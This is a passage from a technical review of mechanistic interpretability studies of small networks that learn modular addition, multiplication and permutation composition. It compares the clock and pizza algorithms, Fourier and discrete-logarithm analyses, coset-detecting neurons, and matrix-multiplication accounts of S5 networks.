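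Distance irrelevance, the third measure, uses only the logit of the correct answer. The analyst groups the input pairs by a − b, computes the standard deviation of this logit within each group, averages the results, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. The measure is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference between the inputs, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other.

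None of these three measures is taken from the embedding spectrum. A Fourier transform could still help tell the two algorithms apart if the analyst applied it to the logits. Expanding the absolute value in the pizza formula produces waves of 2a and 2b, each a third as large as the wave of a + b. The clock formula contains no waves of 2a or 2b.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between these two extremes, blending constant and trainable attention in different proportions. By the two measures, networks with more trainable attention were more likely to use the clock, and the change from pizza to clock came at a higher proportion of trainable attention in wider networks. But even with fully trainable attention, after several attempts at width 1,024, they obtained a network that met their definition of a pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

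Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings, by their strict criterion, in only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other embeddings formed lines or looping curves, which they left unexplained. McCracken and colleagues later explained this apparent difference between networks by applying a Fourier transform to the principal components. They found that the odd shapes appear when two components with different frequencies are plotted against each other.

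### How ReLU neurons double an angle

The formula with absolute values shows that ReLU neurons can double an angle, but trained networks use many more neurons than the formula needs. In a related network, Zhong and colleagues wrote out the weights of 44 neurons that served one circle. The neurons' weighted sum at an angle t was close to 8·cos(2t + 2). This confirmed the doubling but did not explain why those weights produce it.

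Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the phases. They studied a transformer with constant attention, 512 neurons and key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, again with p = 59. Each neuron has one main frequency, an input phase φ and an output phase. The output phase was almost exactly 2φ, and the input phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ therefore adds a multiple of

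ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. Imagine this expression as a curve with φ on the horizontal axis. Each neuron contributes a rectangle whose height is the value of the curve at its own phase and whose width comes from the size of its weights. Together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, and calculus gives that area exactly:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

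where φ runs once around the circle. The identity works because clipping a cosine at 0 creates additional waves, including one at twice the original frequency. The doubled output phases align these double-frequency waves across neurons, while the other waves cancel. For this kind of network, it answers the question that the study of the modulus-113 transformer left open, of how hundreds of clipped sums can produce a clean wave of a + b.

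He et al. observed the same doubling of phases in their ReLU network without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a more general result for networks with separate weights for a and b, so a neuron can have a different phase for each input. If these input phases are random and independent and each neuron's output phase is their sum, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Doubling is the special case in which both input phases are equal.

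### Compact proofs

Yip and colleagues tested their explanation with a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network and takes less computation than testing every input. It has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is running that calculation on a particular network, which gives the guarantee for that network. Understanding the network can shorten the calculation by showing which cases can be treated together. The proof must use worst-case assumptions for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

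Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treated the attention and copying parts separately took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on the full explanation took even fewer operations, around 2²¹, but the best of them guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%.

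The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simpler approximation, the combined error was small in practice, but its worst possible value was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations, since requiring a tight guarantee favors accurate explanations and requiring one that takes little compute favors simple ones.

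Yip and colleagues applied this standard to the layer of neurons. An account that requires running the layer on every input pair does not compress the layer at all. With the integral, they could bound the layer's error from the phases and weights alone, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons plus p. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far a rectangle's height can be from the curve above any point the rectangle covers. They added up these limits and an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled. The errors below are relative to the size of the integral, so a bound under 1 is better than assuming that the layer outputs zero.

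| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error measured on every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The measured errors are good evidence that the layer approximates the integral. The bounds are more than ten times larger because they add up the errors as if they all had the same sign, when in fact rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. The bounds also cover only this step, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

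In 100 of 151 training runs, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82% of those. The integral therefore describes most but not all of the networks.

### Waves that repair the weak pairs

Yip and colleagues studied a network with constant attention, which cannot run the clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues describe it. One of their results nevertheless seemed to contradict the pizza account. When they fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the logits of the whole network, the clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula.

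The explanation lies in a weaker wave that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. In neurons with main frequency 22, for example, it appears at 15, because 44 and 15 are equivalent when p is 59. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When the inputs lie opposite each other, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, and the extra term favours the correct answer most strongly while the pizza score is zero. When the inputs are equal, the extra term counts against the correct answer, but the pizza score is at its highest. The sum of the two terms therefore depends much less on a − b than the pizza formula alone, and so resembles a clock. To separate the two terms, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. For the part of the logits that came from the absolute values, the order was reversed, with an R² of 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for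 the clock.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen these helpers as additional circles in the embedding, which they called accompanying pizzas. In their network, removing these circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They suspected that the circles form early to cover the weak pairs and that weight decay later makes them unimportant. Yip and colleagues used a much weaker weight decay, 0.01 instead of 2, which may be why the repair is so visible in their logits.

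These results weaken the evidence from the clock formula's 95% fit to the logits of the transformer that adds modulo 113. A network that averages its inputs can match the formula even more closely, so a close match does not show that a network adds angles. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by isolating one circle at a time, which removed the accompanying circles, before they compared the formulas.

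### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you split a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each fact leaves several candidates, but only 10 satisfies both. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets.

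A cosine wave can pick out a coset. With modulus 6, a cosine of frequency 2 equals 1 at 0 and 3 and −0.5 everywhere else, so a neuron that follows it is active only on the coset {0, 3}, the numbers divisible by 3. With modulus 7, the same frequency has a period of 3.5, which is not a whole number. The cosine is 1 at 0, 0.62 at 3 and 4, and negative elsewhere, so the neuron is active on {3, 0, 4}. McCracken and colleagues call this an approximate coset. In general, it consists of a central number and the numbers within a few equal steps of it in either direction, where a step forward advances the wave by the smallest possible fraction of its cycle. Here the step is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. Starting from 0, a step forward gives 4 and a step back gives 3.

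Frequency 1 gives the approximate coset {6, 0, 1} and frequency 3 gives {5, 0, 2}. Only 0 is in all three sets. A trained network adds up the scores from each frequency, which has a similar effect to intersecting the sets.

This raises the question of how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues assume that it picks m frequencies at random from those available for modulus n, and they require the correct logit to beat every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ. Their estimate is that this holds if

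m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln n. This threshold is 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113, close to the four and five key frequencies in the networks described above. The match depends partly on the choice of ρ and δ, so a better test is how the number of frequencies grows with n. It grew roughly as ln n in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and in simpler networks with moduli up to 4,999.

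The Chinese Remainder Theorem also needs at most about log n smaller calculations, but the reason is different. A number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, and a prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split, so the shared logarithm is weak evidence that networks imitate the theorem. Networks trained with modulus 66, which has the prime factors 2, 3 and 11, provide better evidence. Across 5,000 of them, McCracken and colleagues found a preference for frequencies that produce exact cosets.

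They also found that, in the first layer of every design, the input to a neuron's ReLU was well described by the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The study of the modulus-113 transformer used products of two waves instead, but it fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. The two descriptions are compatible because applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates such products.

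The theory's central theorem states that neurons are active on approximate cosets, but McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies it. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons follow waves. The logarithmic count is also not universal, since some networks without attention use every frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons reduces the number of frequencies, but they do not know why.

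### One algorithm or two

*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that the clock and the pizza are the same even in their first layer. It re-examines the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, the researchers studied the inputs to all the neurons at that frequency together. These inputs would trace a circle, with one point for each value of a + b, if attention had already added the angles, but would fill a disc if it had averaged the points. In both networks, they filled a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variance.

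A theorem in the same paper connects these shapes to the phases. If every neuron has the same phase for a as for b, the neurons' inputs depend only on the average of the two points and form the disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs preserve both points in four dimensions and form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Across hundreds of training runs, both kinds of transformer had nearly equal phases, while networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together formed a torus. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, and the researchers regard all these networks as computing the same map from the torus to the circle of answers through different intermediate steps.

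They also recomputed the two measures Zhong and colleagues had used. The values for the two kinds of transformer overlapped considerably, so neither measure always distinguished them. But their own tests did detect differences, most clearly in gradient symmetry. They found that a few neurons in the networks with trainable attention did receive products of waves, and they describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. This fits the modulus-113 transformer, where attention formed the products for two of the five key frequencies. These results suggest that a so-called clock network mostly averages, with some multiplication in attention.

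Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on the level of description, because the predictions of the two accounts differ only at some levels.

| Level | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Correct answer for every pair | The same |
| Abstract procedure | About log n frequencies, with neurons active on approximate cosets | The same |
| Logits from one circle | Correct logit does not depend on a − b | Correct logit shrinks to nearly 0 for opposite inputs |
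| Gradients | Generally differ between a and b | Match |
| Inputs to the first neurons | A circle | A disc |

An analyst can use the abstract procedure to make predictions across designs, such as how many frequencies a network will use for a larger modulus, but not to predict which pairs will fail if noise or pruning weakens some of the frequencies. That requires knowing the circuit at each frequency, where adding angles and averaging points have measurably different effects. The two published networks differ at this level in their gradients and in how their logits depend on a − b, although the disc in both means that the trainable-attention network is not strictly a clock.

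## Choosing a transform that fits the operation

Every network described so far adds its inputs, so a Fourier transform over the numbers in their usual order suits it. For other operations, the same transform can produce a dense spectrum, with strength at every frequency, which an analyst might mistake for a sign of a complicated algorithm. In the best-studied case, multiplication modulo a prime, the spectrum is dense because the numbers are listed in the wrong order.

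### A dense spectrum for multiplication

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with p = 97 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a range of polynomials. They introduced two measures based on the sizes of a weight matrix's cosine and sine coefficients at each frequency. Fourier frequency density is the share of coefficients that exceed half the largest coefficient of the same kind (cosine or sine), so it is low for a sparse spectrum. The Fourier coefficient ratio is the smaller of the two coefficients at each frequency divided by the larger, averaged over all frequencies. A low ratio means that most frequencies are nearly all cosine or nearly all sine.

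The density fell and the ratio stayed high in the embeddings of networks that learned addition. For multiplication, the density stayed at 1, its maximum, while the ratio fell because cosines came to dominate. Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication uses all frequencies, but did not try to write out an algorithm for it.

One of their own experiments suggests a simpler explanation: the middle of the network may do much the same job for multiplication and addition, with the two differing in how the network encodes numbers and reads out answers. They took a transformer trained on multiplication, froze everything except the embedding and output weights, and retrained it on addition. It generalized faster than a network trained from scratch. With little training data, transferring from addition to multiplication also worked. Frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two operations.

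### The discrete logarithm

Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition once the numbers have new labels. Take p = 7 and the powers of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Every number from 1 to 6 appears once among the powers of 3 modulo 7, so 3 is a generator. A number's exponent is its discrete logarithm. The numbers 4 and 5 happen to have exponents 4 and 5. To multiply them, we add their exponents modulo 6, because the powers repeat after six steps. This gives 3, and the number with exponent 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. Zero is not a power of 3, so it needs separate treatment.

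A network can therefore multiply with the clock algorithm if its embedding holds waves of the logarithm. The wave with one cycle over the six exponents has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 in logarithmic order. For the numbers 1 to 6 in their usual order, the same values read 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1. Suppose an embedding holds this cosine, the matching sine and nothing else, with an entry of 0 for the number 0. Its combined amplitudes are:

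| Frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic order, without 0 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual order, with 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The second row is exactly flat, as it would be for any prime p. A classical result about Gauss sums implies that such a pair of waves has the same amplitude, √p, at every nonzero frequency of the usual order, so a single frequency is enough to produce the densest possible spectrum.

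The cosines also have a likely explanation. Replacing a by −a shifts its logarithm by (p − 1)/2. A wave with an even frequency is unchanged by this shift, so it contains only ordinary cosines, while a wave with an odd frequency changes sign and contains only sines. The bias toward cosines that Furuta and colleagues found would follow if even frequencies dominated their networks.

### Evidence from trained networks

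*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) had already used the logarithm in its analysis. It gives hand-written weights for a two-layer network that multiplies with perfect accuracy. Each neuron's weights follow a wave of a single frequency in the logarithm, and together the neurons cover all the frequencies. Doshi and colleagues then trained networks with p = 97, put the weights in logarithmic order and took their Fourier transform. The neurons' weights became periodic in this order as the networks learned. These networks had no attention and used squaring instead of a ReLU as their activation function.

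In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen repeated the test on a ReLU transformer with the same design and training settings as the network that adds modulo 113. The inputs ran from 1 to 112. The paper counts Doshi and colleagues among those who used the ordinary transform, but they had reordered their weights.

| | Usual order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
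| Key frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

With 3 as the generator, the four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. A different generator would renumber them but leave the spectrum equally sparse, so the analyst's choice of generator can't produce the sparsity. Frequency 56 is half of 112, so its wave alternates between 1 and −1 from one exponent to the next. The wave is 1 for numbers that are perfect squares modulo 113 and −1 for those that aren't. Addition modulo an odd prime has no frequency like this.

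In follow-up runs, Nguyen found four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes from 59 to 113, and the same mechanism in about 80% of random seeds for the prime 113. The paper does not explain what the networks from the other 20% do. It also reports no ablations, so the results don't show whether the network's answers depend on the four frequencies. The spectra alone don't establish that the network runs the "clock" algorithm, because a network that runs the pizza algorithm would also have single-frequency neurons.

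In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) tested how much the order matters by comparing different orders on the same activations. The activations came from 60 two-layer transformers trained on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. Sivasankar averaged each neuron's output over all pairs with the same answer, then transformed the resulting list in logarithmic, usual and random order. The score is the share of neurons with the same strongest frequency, rescaled so that 0 means an even split and 1 means full agreement.

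The logarithmic order was the first to reach a score of 0.5 in all 60 networks. This is partly because even untrained networks score higher in that order. When the threshold was a fixed increase over each order's untrained score, the logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each prime.

The wrong orders also revealed some structure, but slowly. In an artificial layer where every neuron carries the same wave, the score is 1 in logarithmic order and typically 0.35 to 0.40 in the others, because the neurons still share a pattern when the wave is scrambled. An analyst using the wrong transform may therefore see faint or late structure and underestimate it. Sivasankar's measurements come from one layer, which may not perform the main computation. Removing that layer from an earlier addition network reduced accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points.

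### Polynomials with a hidden addition

For a² + b², Furuta and colleagues found an embedding with a cosine bias, as in multiplication, and a sparse neuron-logit map, as in addition. For (a + b)² the embedding was the sparse part. A hypothesis from Doshi and colleagues makes sense of both. They propose that standard training succeeds on polynomials that have the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)) modulo p

where g₁ and g₂ relabel the inputs and h relabels the sum. In multiplication, g₁ and g₂ are logarithms and h turns the exponent back into a number. In a² + b² only the inputs need new labels, and in (a + b)² only the output does. The right order can thus differ between the two ends of one network. The cosine bias for a² + b² fits as well, because a and −a have the same square.

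Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern for a² + ab + b². But with 30% of the pairs for training, the network reached only 34% accuracy on the rest, so there may have been no general algorithm to find. Doshi and colleagues saw the same divide when they made small changes to polynomials that their networks could learn:

| Polynomial, modulo 97 | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% |
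| (4a + b²)³ + ab | 2.27% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | 3.93% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | 72.32% |

The last row doesn't fit a sharp boundary, and neither does a² + ab + b², which Furuta's networks learned from 80% of the pairs. Doshi and colleagues haven't proved the hypothesis, but they built a network by hand, from separate multiplying and adding parts, that computes polynomials outside this form with 100% accuracy. Suitable weights exist, so the obstacle is in training.

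### Composite moduli

When the modulus is not prime, some multiplications cannot be undone. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so you can't recover the other factor from the product 12 and the factor 3. Therefore, no single logarithm covers all the nonzero numbers.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) divides the numbers into strata by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15 there are four strata: the eight numbers that share no factor with 15, then {3, 6, 9, 12}, {5, 10} and {0}. Multiplication can be undone within a stratum. In {3, 6, 9, 12}, the number 6 acts as 1, since 6 × 9 = 54 leaves remainder 9, and likewise for the others. The powers of 3 run through all four members in the order 3, 9, 12, 6, so the stratum has its own logarithm and DFT over four positions.

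Chen and colleagues propose that a network first identifies the stratum that contains the answer, then compares the candidates within it. For 4 × 3, it would test the candidate 12 by multiplying the product by 3, the inverse of 12 within that stratum. This gives 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves remainder 6. Because 6 acts as 1 within the stratum, 12 gets the highest score.

They tested this on a one-layer transformer with modulus 165, or 3 × 5 × 11, which has eight strata. The largest has 80 numbers, which aren't all powers of a single number. But *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that any finite commutative group, meaning a set with a reversible operation in which order doesn't matter, splits into modular additions that run side by side. For these 80 numbers, the additions are modulo 2, 4 and 10, so the DFT has three dimensions.

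For each stratum, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the embedding's variance a few key frequencies explain. They then fitted the logits with waves at those frequencies, using the local inverses.

| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in stratum | Key frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
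| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |

The embedding result is most impressive in the first row, where a tenth of the frequencies explain nearly all of the variance. A high percentage means less in the small strata, where about half of the frequencies count as key. The logits follow the opposite trend, with more than a quarter of their variance unexplained in the largest stratum.

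The proposed first step has weaker support. One attention head's pattern follows the boundaries between strata, while the other three heads' patterns vary within strata. Similar block patterns appeared with other random seeds and with moduli 113, 143 and 154. Chen and colleagues call their evidence "only correlational", and they leave the study of multiplication inside the neurons for later work. The account also requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor. Modulo 4, the number 2 is alone in its stratum, and 2 × 2 = 0 falls outside it, so that stratum has no identity element.

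### Finding the basis from the network

In all of these studies, the analyst took the order from the task's algebra. Without knowing the algebra, it is risky to try orders until a spectrum looks sparse, because the numbers 1 to 112 have 112! possible orders and almost any list of values can be arranged to rise and then fall like a wave.

Principal components can be computed without ordering the inputs, but interpreting them can still require the right order. Nguyen's components for the embedding looked like noise when plotted in the usual order, but several looked like waves in logarithmic order. An analyst who did not know about the logarithm would probably have dismissed them, even though the method had found the right directions.

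*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports a related result for Recursive Feature Machines, which learn features without a neural network by using the average gradients of a model's predictions. On modular arithmetic, they learned block-circulant features, as neural networks did. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors are the Fourier waves. The waves therefore emerge without anyone specifying them. The shifts, too, are visible only when the rows and columns are in a suitable order.

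General-purpose tools have had modest success on the addition network. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) computes directions from the network. These directions were more relevant to the network's output than principal components, but about as hard to interpret. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tests crosscoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a network's activations. The researchers added a penalty that pushes each neuron towards a single feature, but the reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. They attribute this to the fact that a neuron needs both a sine and a cosine wave.

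Researchers can also use sparsity as the criterion for finding a symmetry, as *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) does for continuous symmetries such as rotations.

The most direct method recovers the operation itself from the network's weights. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, if a network's output stays the same when a symmetry acts on its input, its weights must match the Fourier transform of the symmetry group, up to a linear change. Each group element g then has a list of weights W(g), with one entry per wave. Combining two elements multiplies their waves, just as adding two angles multiplies the corresponding complex numbers. The analyst can therefore find the product of g and h by multiplying W(g) and W(h) entry by entry and looking for the element whose list is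 closest to the result.

Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of signals related by an unknown group element, and recovered the correct multiplication table for three groups with six or eight elements. One of these groups was non-commutative, so its Fourier transform requires matrices in place of single numbers. The method usually still worked when they added noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5. But the networks were specially designed, with complex-valued weights, and were trained to ignore a symmetry rather than to compute an operation. Marchetti and colleagues do not know whether the theory extends to attention.

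## Permutation groups: three explanations of the same networks

Unlike addition and multiplication, composing permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects) usually gives a different result when the order is reversed, so no relabelling can turn it into addition. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied small networks of nearly the same design that compose permutations of five objects. All three saw the weights concentrate on a few elementary patterns of a generalized Fourier transform, but they explained the computation differently.

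### Permutations of three objects

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The operation must be associative, there must be an identity element e that leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element x must have an inverse x⁻¹ that combines with it to give e. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. The six permutations of the objects 1, 2 and 3 form a group under composition: the identity, the swaps s₁₂, s₁₃ and s₂₃, the rotation r that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the opposite rotation r².

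The product xy means "apply y, then x". Swapping 1 and 3, then 1 and 2, gives s₁₂s₁₃ = r², while the reverse order gives s₁₃s₁₂ = r.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as {e, s₂₃}, the permutations that leave 1 in place. Multiplying all its members by one fixed element gives a coset. Putting the fixed element on the left gives the cosets {e, s₂₃}, {s₁₂, r} and {s₁₃, r²}, each containing the permutations that send 1 to the same place. Putting it on the right gives {e, s₂₃}, {s₁₂, r²} and {s₁₃, r}, each containing the permutations that send the same object to 1.

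A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every element so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. The permutations of three objects have three irreducible representations, or irreps:

- The trivial irrep assigns 1 to everything.
- The sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations (e, r and r², which take an even number of swaps) and −1 to odd ones.
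- The standard irrep uses 2 × 2 matrices. Label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3. Each permutation is then the rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way.

For addition modulo p, each frequency k supplies such a representation, in which the number a is a rotation through the angle 2πka/p. The Fourier transform therefore extends to any finite group if irreps take the place of frequencies. For a list f with one number per element, Stander and colleagues define it as

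F(ρ) = Σ f(x) · ρ(x)

with a sum over all elements x. The result for each irrep is a matrix instead of a single complex number, and an inverse formula recovers the list exactly.

For example, let f be 1 on the coset {e, s₂₃} and 0 elsewhere. The trivial irrep gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the sign irrep gives 1 − 1 = 0. In the two-dimensional irrep, if corner 1 lies on the horizontal axis, s₂₃ is the reflection that keeps the first coordinate and reverses the second. Adding its matrix to the identity gives a matrix with 2 as its top left entry and zeros elsewhere. So apart from the constant term, a list that marks a coset has all its strength at one irrep.

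S₅, the group in the dispute, has 120 permutations and seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. An analyst has to construct the irreps' matrices before computing any spectrum. Sivasankar did this and checked that the squared dimensions add up to 120 and that the matrices multiply as the permutations do, with errors no larger than 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### The sign circuit

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, set up the basic experiment. The network has separate embeddings for the left and right permutations, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 120 logits. It trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. Since the weights before the ReLU can be multiplied together in advance, the logit for a candidate z is

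Σ outᵢ(z) · ReLU(leftᵢ(x) + rightᵢ(y))

summed over the neurons i, plus a bias for each z in some versions. Every neuron thus has three lists of 120 numbers, and each list has a group Fourier transform.

The simplest circuit in these networks determines only whether the product is even or odd. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, write it with two neurons:

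N₁ = ReLU(sgn(x) − sgn(y))

N₂ = ReLU(sgn(y) − sgn(x))

score(z) = sgn(z) · (1 − N₁ − N₂)

where sgn is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. The bias supplies the first term in the brackets.

| x | y | N₁ | N₂ | Score of even z | Score of odd z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Odd | Even | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

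The score equals sgn(x)·sgn(y)·sgn(z), so all three accounts fit this circuit. It multiplies two 1 × 1 matrices, detects which coset of the even permutations contains the product, and can be described as permuting the set {1, −1}. But the circuit only narrows 120 candidates to 60, and the accounts differ over how the network finds the correct one among those 60.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the embeddings hold ρ(x) and ρ(y), that the neurons multiply them to obtain ρ(xy), and that the output weights compute the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is highest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when z = xy. With the triangle matrices, the right answer scores 2, the three candidates that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the two that differ by a rotation score −1. For modular addition the trace is 2·cos(w(a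 + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

In their main network, the sign and standard irreps explained almost all the variance in the embeddings and 94% of it in the output weights. Seven neurons belonged to the sign irrep, 119 to the standard irrep, and two never fired. The traces for these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

The ablations also fit this explanation. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(xy) from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of a network that gives all 120 answers equal probability. Removing ρ(x) and ρ(y) had no effect. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the neurons' contribution with the exact entries of ρ(xy), the loss fell by 70%.

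These tests show that the network depends on ρ(xy), but they don't show that the neurons compute it by multiplying matrices. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons came from ρ(xy), compared with about 77% from ρ(x) and ρ(y). Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication explicitly only for one-dimensional irreps, so the ReLU step remains unexplained, as it was in the study of the modulus-113 transformer.

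### Detecting cosets

Stander and colleagues used the same design and found no matrix multiplication beyond the sign irrep. They noticed that a neuron's left and right inputs take only a few distinct values and are constant on the cosets of a subgroup.

One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether xy sends object 5 to 1. Its left input depends on which object x sends to 1, and its right input on where y sends 5:

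| Object m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left input if x sends m to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right input if y sends 5 to m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If y sends 5 to 2 and x sends 2 to 1, the inputs are −2 and 2, which sum to zero. The sum is zero exactly when y sends 5 to the object that x sends to 1, so that the product sends 5 to 1. Any other pair gives a nonzero sum, but ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron fires, the product does not send 5 to 1, and the output weights favour the candidate permutations that don't. Knowing whether the product sends j to i for all 25 pairs (i, j) identifies the permutation.

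To find each neuron's subgroup, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅. For each subgroup, they added up the neuron's variances within the cosets and divided the total by its overall variance. The lowest ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of the neurons in 128 networks for S₅ and 100 networks for permutations of six objects, and below 10⁻⁶ for most of those neurons. Removing the few neurons whose lowest ratio was 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for S₅.

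They also intervened on properties that should matter if the coset account is correct. Reversing the sign of one input, for example, should destroy the cancellation, while reversing both should preserve it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect every failure to cancel. The results matched these predictions.

### Permuting a set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found a structure that combines the two earlier accounts. The standard irrep of S₅ uses 4 × 4 matrices, and these permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, just as the 2 × 2 matrices permute the corners of a triangle. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. A neuron belongs to a pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, and up to scaling its weights are

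left(x) = b·ρ(x)a

right(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′

out(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′

where a is one direction that all the neurons in the circuit share. Take b to be corner 1 and b′ to be corner 5. The ReLU then compares the positions of two corners along a: the corner that x sends to 1, and the corner to which y sends 5. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example can be read as these positions.

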